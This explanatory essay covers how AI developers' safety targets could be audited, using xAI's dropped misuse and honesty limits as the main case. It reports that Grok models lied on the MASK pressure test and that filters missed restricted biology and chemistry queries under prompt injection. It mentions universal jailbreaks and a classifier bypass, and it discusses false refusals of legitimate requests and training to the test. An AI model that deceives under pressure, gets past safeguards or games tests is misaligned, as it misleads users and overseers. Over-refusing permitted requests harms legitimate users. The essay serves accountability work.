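In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a numerical limit on misuse. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allowed a system to be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio. A second limit, on dishonesty, allowed the model to lie on less than half of the 1,000 questions in MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs. On June 30, 2026, xAI adopted a new framework that contains neither limit.

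### What happened to xAI's limits

The misuse limit was ambiguous from the start. A critic objected in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not specified whether its limit of 1 in 20 included jailbreaks. Including them made a large difference in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which reported how often the company's input filter missed restricted queries, both when users asked directly and when they added text meant to manipulate the system (prompt injection).

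| Restricted queries | Missed when asked directly | Missed with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The filter's miss rate was within the 1-in-20 limit on direct questions but well above it under attack. The model behind the filter also refuses some requests, so users probably got answers less often than these figures suggest. xAI's limit applied to the combined rate for the filter and model, which xAI did not publish.

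The honesty limit, a dishonesty rate of 50%, was clearer, and xAI exceeded it. Six days after the date on the framework, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). It noted that this was worse than Grok 4's rate but did not mention the limit. It said the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that customers could use this one for general chat.

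There may have been a second breach a month later. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. xAI had not said which mode the limit covered. Grok 4.1 then scored 49% in one mode and 46% in the other. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by about three percentage points, so a score of 49% is too close to the limit to show that the model's true rate was below it. A developer that declares a limit should specify whether it applies to the measured score or to the top of the margin of error.

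In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated both limits word for word, still with no exception for coding models, and stated that it complied with California's SB 53. Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dropped the numbers. Under this version, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable by reviewing "risk tiers" that have no numbers attached, adding a safety margin and making an overall judgment.

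xAI gave no reason for the change. The new text borrows much of its terminology from the EU's Code of Practice, so the limits may simply have fallen out when somebody rewrote the document for European regulators. There is also a legal motive that would apply to any developer. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and a number is much easier to break demonstrably than a promise to exercise judgment. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

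xAI gave up the misuse limit when its models seemed to be meeting it. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) reports that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries, so it missed 2.1% and 3.3%. xAI reported no misses in either field for Grok 4.6. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether these queries were as hard as those used for the old limit.

The honesty scores are even harder to compare over time. They fell from 49% for Grok 4.1 to 27% in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but xAI modified the test for Grok 4.20, and for Grok 4.5 it stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. Excluding those answers may well make the test fairer, but the fall reflects changes in both the models and the scoring. xAI now treats the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's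 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* says the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below its framework's "safety thresholds", but the framework gives no figures to compare with the model's scores.

### Checking a target against a company's own records

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta propose a way to catch missed targets without running new tests. Their paper is about removing posts from online platforms. It is theoretical, and they have not tried the method on real records.

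Suppose a platform declares in advance that at most 3% of its automated removals will be mistakes. If someone appeals a removal and the platform restores the post after reviewing the same evidence under the same rules, it has conceded that the removal was wrong. The number of posts restored this way is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. It would be a poor estimate of the total, because most people never appeal and those who do are not typical, but the mistakes nobody appealed can only add to it.

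Some reversals will themselves be mistakes, for example when a reviewer restores a post out of goodwill. If D is the number of removals, R the number of reversals and ε the share of reversals that were mistaken, the platform has missed an error budget of b whenever

(1 − ε) × R/D > b

In Agarwal and colleagues' illustration, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. Its 3% budget allowed 30,000 mistakes, so it missed its target unless more than 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were wrong. An auditor can use this result without knowing the true value of ε, by judging whether the platform could plausibly be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it grants.

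The check can also reveal a breach before all the reversals have arrived. The breach is visible at the 30,000th reversal, about 64% of the way to the eventual total of 47,000. A platform heading for 150,000 reversals would reach that point after 20% of them.

User reports set a similar minimum on misses. If the platform removed a post under the same rules only after a user reported it, the system had missed that post. With 140,000 confirmed misses and at most a million correct removals, the system caught at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, of the posts that broke the rules, which would fall short of a 95% target. This calculation works only if the million includes all such posts the platform removed, by whatever route.

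Agarwal and colleagues say that when the check shows a breach, the most likely explanation is a mismatch in the records. The reversals might include posts removed in an earlier period, or a batch that engineers restored after a software fault. The platform should rule out such a mismatch before it blames the system.

A result within the budget does not show that the system met its target, because few reversals could mean either few mistakes or an appeal form that users can't find. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, at most 2% can be reversed, however many were wrong, so the check cannot detect a breach of a budget of 2% or more. Agarwal and colleagues would label that result uninformative rather than clean.

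They also warn against having experts recheck a random sample of removals, work out the highest error rate consistent with it, and raise an alarm if reversals exceed that rate. If wrongful removals double and the sample correctly reflects this, that maximum rate doubles too and the alarm doesn't go off. The alarm can reveal a faulty sample but provides little information about the system, so auditors have to compare the reversals with a target fixed beforehand.

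### Appeals against refusals

People generally know when an AI model has refused them if the safeguard is visible. A developer could let them appeal and count how many refusals are reversed, but the method needs some changes.

The error budget has to be a share of legitimate requests rather than blocked requests, because most of what a good classifier blocks may be innocent. Nobody knows exactly how many requests are legitimate, but an auditor can divide the number of errors by all requests instead, which gives a slightly lower but still valid minimum for the error rate.

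With that denominator, the check has trouble detecting moderate breaches. Suppose a developer allows false refusals on 0.05% of 100 million requests, or 50,000, and the true number is 100,000 (all figures are invented). The records show the breach only if users successfully appeal more than half of the false refusals. Few people will appeal when they can rephrase the question in a minute. If users successfully appeal 2% of the false refusals, the count is 2,000 and the developer appears to be comfortably within its limit.

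The check works better when a safeguard refuses a group's legitimate requests far more often than the limit allows. If the limit for research biologists is 5% and the safeguard refuses 56% of their legitimate requests, successful appeals against about 9% of those refusals are enough to show the breach. Biologists who depend on a model for their work also have more reason to appeal than someone with a passing question.

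Appeals against AI refusals will often contain new evidence. For example, a penetration tester might attach a letter from the owner of the system under test. Under Agarwal and colleagues' rules, such an appeal leads to a new decision, since the classifier never saw the letter and its first answer may have been reasonable. A developer should count reversals on the original text, which show classifier errors, separately from reversals that depend on new evidence, which show how many people need verified access.

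Attackers can also appeal refusals, and one who wins gets a dangerous answer. Reviewers would therefore have to be strict about biological weapons, so they would reverse fewer refusals, and appeals would be a weaker check on wrongful ones. To address this, a reviewer could record that a refusal was probably wrong, so that it counts against the limit, but withhold the answer until the user has proved who they are.

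### Misses that nobody reports

Usually the only person who sees a harmful answer from an AI model is the one who asked for it. xAI's 2025 framework argues that this privacy makes third-party reports less useful than they are for social media, where other people can see a harmful post and report it. A count of user reports would be close to zero whether the safeguard was good or terrible.

The calculation would not work even with a complete list of misses. In the earlier example, a classifier blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests, along with about 100,000 legitimate ones. If the developer found all 10 misses but counted every block as correct, it would conclude that the classifier caught at most 100,090 of 100,100 harmful requests, or 99.99%, when it actually caught 90%. The formula works for social networks because most of their removals are correct. An AI developer would first have to review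 a sample of its blocks to estimate how many were correct. A limit on confirmed misses per year avoids this problem because it does not require a count of correct blocks.

Developers have to look for the attacks their safeguards miss, and some pay bounties to outsiders who report jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, says Meta's bounties cover some catastrophic risks. But a bounty report is hard to compare with a target unless the auditor also knows how much time people spent searching without success. Suppose the target is that a universal jailbreak should take 1,000 hours to find on average, and someone finds one in 40. If that person was the only one looking, this is strong evidence of a breach, because a safeguard that just met the target would fail that quickly only about 4% of the time. If 200 people each looked for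 40 hours, they spent 8,000 hours in total, and the same safeguard would have yielded about eight jailbreaks rather than one. A bounty programme therefore needs to record the hours of the people who found nothing.

Monitoring after the event finds misses in real traffic, and each one that staff confirm adds to the minimum number of failures. However, the monitor and the blocking classifier may fail to flag the same kinds of dangerous content, and the records would then show few misses even if there were many. A developer can also report fewer misses by monitoring less, so it should publish how much traffic it rechecked.

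Planted tests come closest to an ordinary measurement. An auditor opens normal accounts, sends harmful requests without warning the staff who run the safeguards, and counts the answers. The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots was an exercise of this kind. Because the auditor knows how many requests were harmful, the result is an estimate of the miss rate instead of only a minimum. For a limit of 1 in 20 and 300 independent requests, the result could be read like this:

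| Harmful requests answered, out of 300 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | The safeguard meets the limit |
| 9 to 22 | The test does not settle it |
| 23 or more | The safeguard breaches the limit |

If the true rate were exactly 1 in 20, a result in the top row would occur by chance less than 4% of the time, as would a result in the bottom row. Repeating the test raises the risk of a false alarm. A safeguard exactly at the limit, tested every month, would have about a 30% chance of at least one apparent breach in a year. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand how many tests to run and whether one apparent breach is enough to conclude that the target was missed.

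The planted requests should include the best attacks available to the attacker named in the target. The auditor also has to keep dangerous answers secure and arrange in advance for someone senior at the developer to know about the test. Otherwise, the developer could report a planted account to the police.

Incident investigations provide the last kind of record. After an attack or an arrest, investigators can ask whether the person used a model and what output they got from it. If a developer claims that its model adds at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, the chance of one or more in five years should be at most about 5%, so a confirmed case in that time would be strong evidence against the claim. Five years without a case would be only weak evidence for it, because a model that added ten times the claimed maximum would still have about a 61% chance of causing none.

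### What each auditor could see in 2026

| Auditor | What it could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | All traffic, blocks, complaints and classifier settings | It judges its own work |
| Outside testers | Answers from released products, and sometimes early or unrestricted versions | They see no real traffic or appeals |
| Government institutes | Safeguards in detail, sometimes before and after a change | The United States had no standing process for judging reported jailbreaks when the Fable 5 dispute began |
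| Regulators | Published frameworks and reports | They usually have no number to check against |

Of the possible auditors, developers have by far the most information but the least independence. A strong internal audit team would help, but seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving one. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and urges Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their own frameworks.

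Outside testers can show that a company's own figures are incomplete. In July 2026, xAI reported that 0.73% of its jailbreak tests had succeeded against Grok 4.5. That same month, FAR.AI published its cheap universal jailbreaks for the model. Both results can be right, because xAI averaged over many attacks, most of which failed, whereas FAR.AI searched for the few that worked on most requests.

A similar gap appeared with Grok 4.6. In xAI's own tests, it refused every dangerous biology query. A harder test by an outside company, LatchBio, disguises hazardous tasks as ordinary research. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on that test both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. A model with such scores could still fail to refuse many hazardous tasks. LatchBio also found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather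 than a separate block, which a developer's summary figure would not show.

How much outsiders can see depends on the access the developer gives them. For Grok 4.20, xAI let third parties test an early version's refusals. Engineers could use the results to improve the model, but the results could not certify the version xAI released.

Government institutes can get deeper access, as CAISI did when it tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. Their findings are less useful to the public if they release only a verdict. For example, CAISI considered both sets of safeguards extraordinarily strong, but without a declared target, nobody could say what they were strong enough for.

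Regulators mostly see documents. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the AI Office, and large developers in California must publish theirs. Neither requirement shows officials how a model responds when someone asks it for help with a weapon.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, goes further on reporting. Agarwal and colleagues write that it requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and requires the largest to break down accuracy by language. The official templates, adopted in 2024, ask for precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts the system caught), along with the method behind each figure. But the act does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform that reports 90% precision gives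 the public useful information but breaks no commitment, even if people expected a higher figure.

The act also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform could define it as the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed. Reversals could then not serve as an independent check on the published figure, because the figure would be calculated from them, and the platform could improve it by rejecting more appeals.

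The European Commission counted about 165 million contested moderation decisions over two years, of which platforms overturned about 30%. These totals combine many companies and kinds of decision, so they cannot show whether any one platform is doing well.

For AI safeguards, each party could do the part of the work it does best. The developer would supply the counts, an outside auditor would trace a sample back to the logs and run the planted tests, and a regulator would keep the declared target on file with its date and definitions. The regulator would not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, just as a building official checks drawings without computing the chance of collapse.

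### How developers could game a target

The easiest way for a developer to meet its target is to set a loose one. xAI's honesty limit, for example, allowed a model to lie on almost half of the questions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring a company to publish the figure it uses internally to set goals and to explain any revision. A regulator could also compare the limit with recent results. For instance, a limit of 1 in 20 would have let Grok 4.5's miss rate rise by half in chemistry and more than double in biology. But tightening the limit automatically after every good result would be a mistake, because it would give developers a reason to hold back improvements.

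A company can also keep the number and change what it applies to. xAI did this in effect when it excused Grok Code Fast 1 as a coding model. An honest mistake in the definition can also alter the results. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier refusal results had mistakenly covered only English prompts instead of the intended six languages. Companies should publish the definition with the target, including the products, languages, user groups and types of attack, and allow only exceptions they announce before release. When a company improves a test, it should score at least one model under both the old and new versions. A Grok 4.5 score under the original MASK marking would have shown how much of the fall came from the new marking.

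Training to the test is hard to detect. Engineers who know the restricted queries in a test can train a filter to recognise those and little else, perhaps without intending to, since fixing known failures is a normal part of their job. An outside body should therefore keep some of the queries hidden and replace them once the developer has seen them. If the filter missed 1% of the known queries and 12% of the hidden ones (invented figures), the difference would reveal the problem.

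If successful appeals count against a limit, a developer can stay under it by rejecting more appeals, so a drop in reversals alone should never count as an improvement. An independent body could recheck a sample of rejected appeals. Under the Digital Services Act, out-of-court bodies review disputes that users bring to them, and in the first half of 2025 they overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Users chose which cases to bring, so the figure does not mean that half of all rejections were wrong. An auditor of AI refusals should draw the sample at random to avoid this bias.

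Finally, a company can drop the number altogether. xAI is one of several companies that have retreated from commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Stelling and colleagues note that when companies revise their frameworks without listing the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. A company should have to publish such a list, and a model released under one limit should stay subject to it until the company withdraws the model or an outside body approves the change.

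These rules would work only if they applied to every large developer. California's law currently fines companies for missing a number they have published but does not require them to publish one, so it rewards companies that stay vague.

### What should follow a breach

xAI's breach of its limit had no visible consequences. Its 2025 framework listed steps it might take against an imminent catastrophe, such as cutting off accounts or temporarily shutting a system down, but none for a missed limit. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to its release decisions and called the thresholds effectively non-binding, though the Institute's evidence predates the June 2026 framework.

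When a developer publishes a target, it should also publish how it will respond to breaking each limit. If the records suggest too many false refusals, it can take a week or two to check for errors in the data before changing anything. If planted tests suggest that a safeguard on biological weapons is failing, it should restrict the affected requests at once and check the data afterwards, because a delay could give an attacker the help they need, and an unnecessary restriction would inconvenience biologists for only a few days.

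The developer should then report the size of the breach, when it began and which users or products it affected, leaving out details that would help attackers. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, and the same duty would make sense for a failed safeguard. After the repair, the auditor should test both limits again, because a repair that satisfies one can break the other. For example, when Anthropic fixed the bypass that had led to Fable 5's suspension, the new classifier also refused more routine coding requests. If the developer misses its deadline, it could restrict the affected subject to verified users until the safeguard passes.

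Sometimes the limit itself will be wrong. xAI might have had good reason to want a different honesty limit for a coding tool than for a general assistant, but it could have argued for that before the release, or delayed the release to do so. After a breach, the developer should publish the cause first and propose any new limit separately, so that outsiders can judge the failure against the limit that was in force.

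Penalties should be heaviest when a developer hides a breach of its target and lightest when it finds and reports the breach itself. Most breaches will be found only if the developer looks for them, and fining it for every breach it reports would give it a reason to stop looking.
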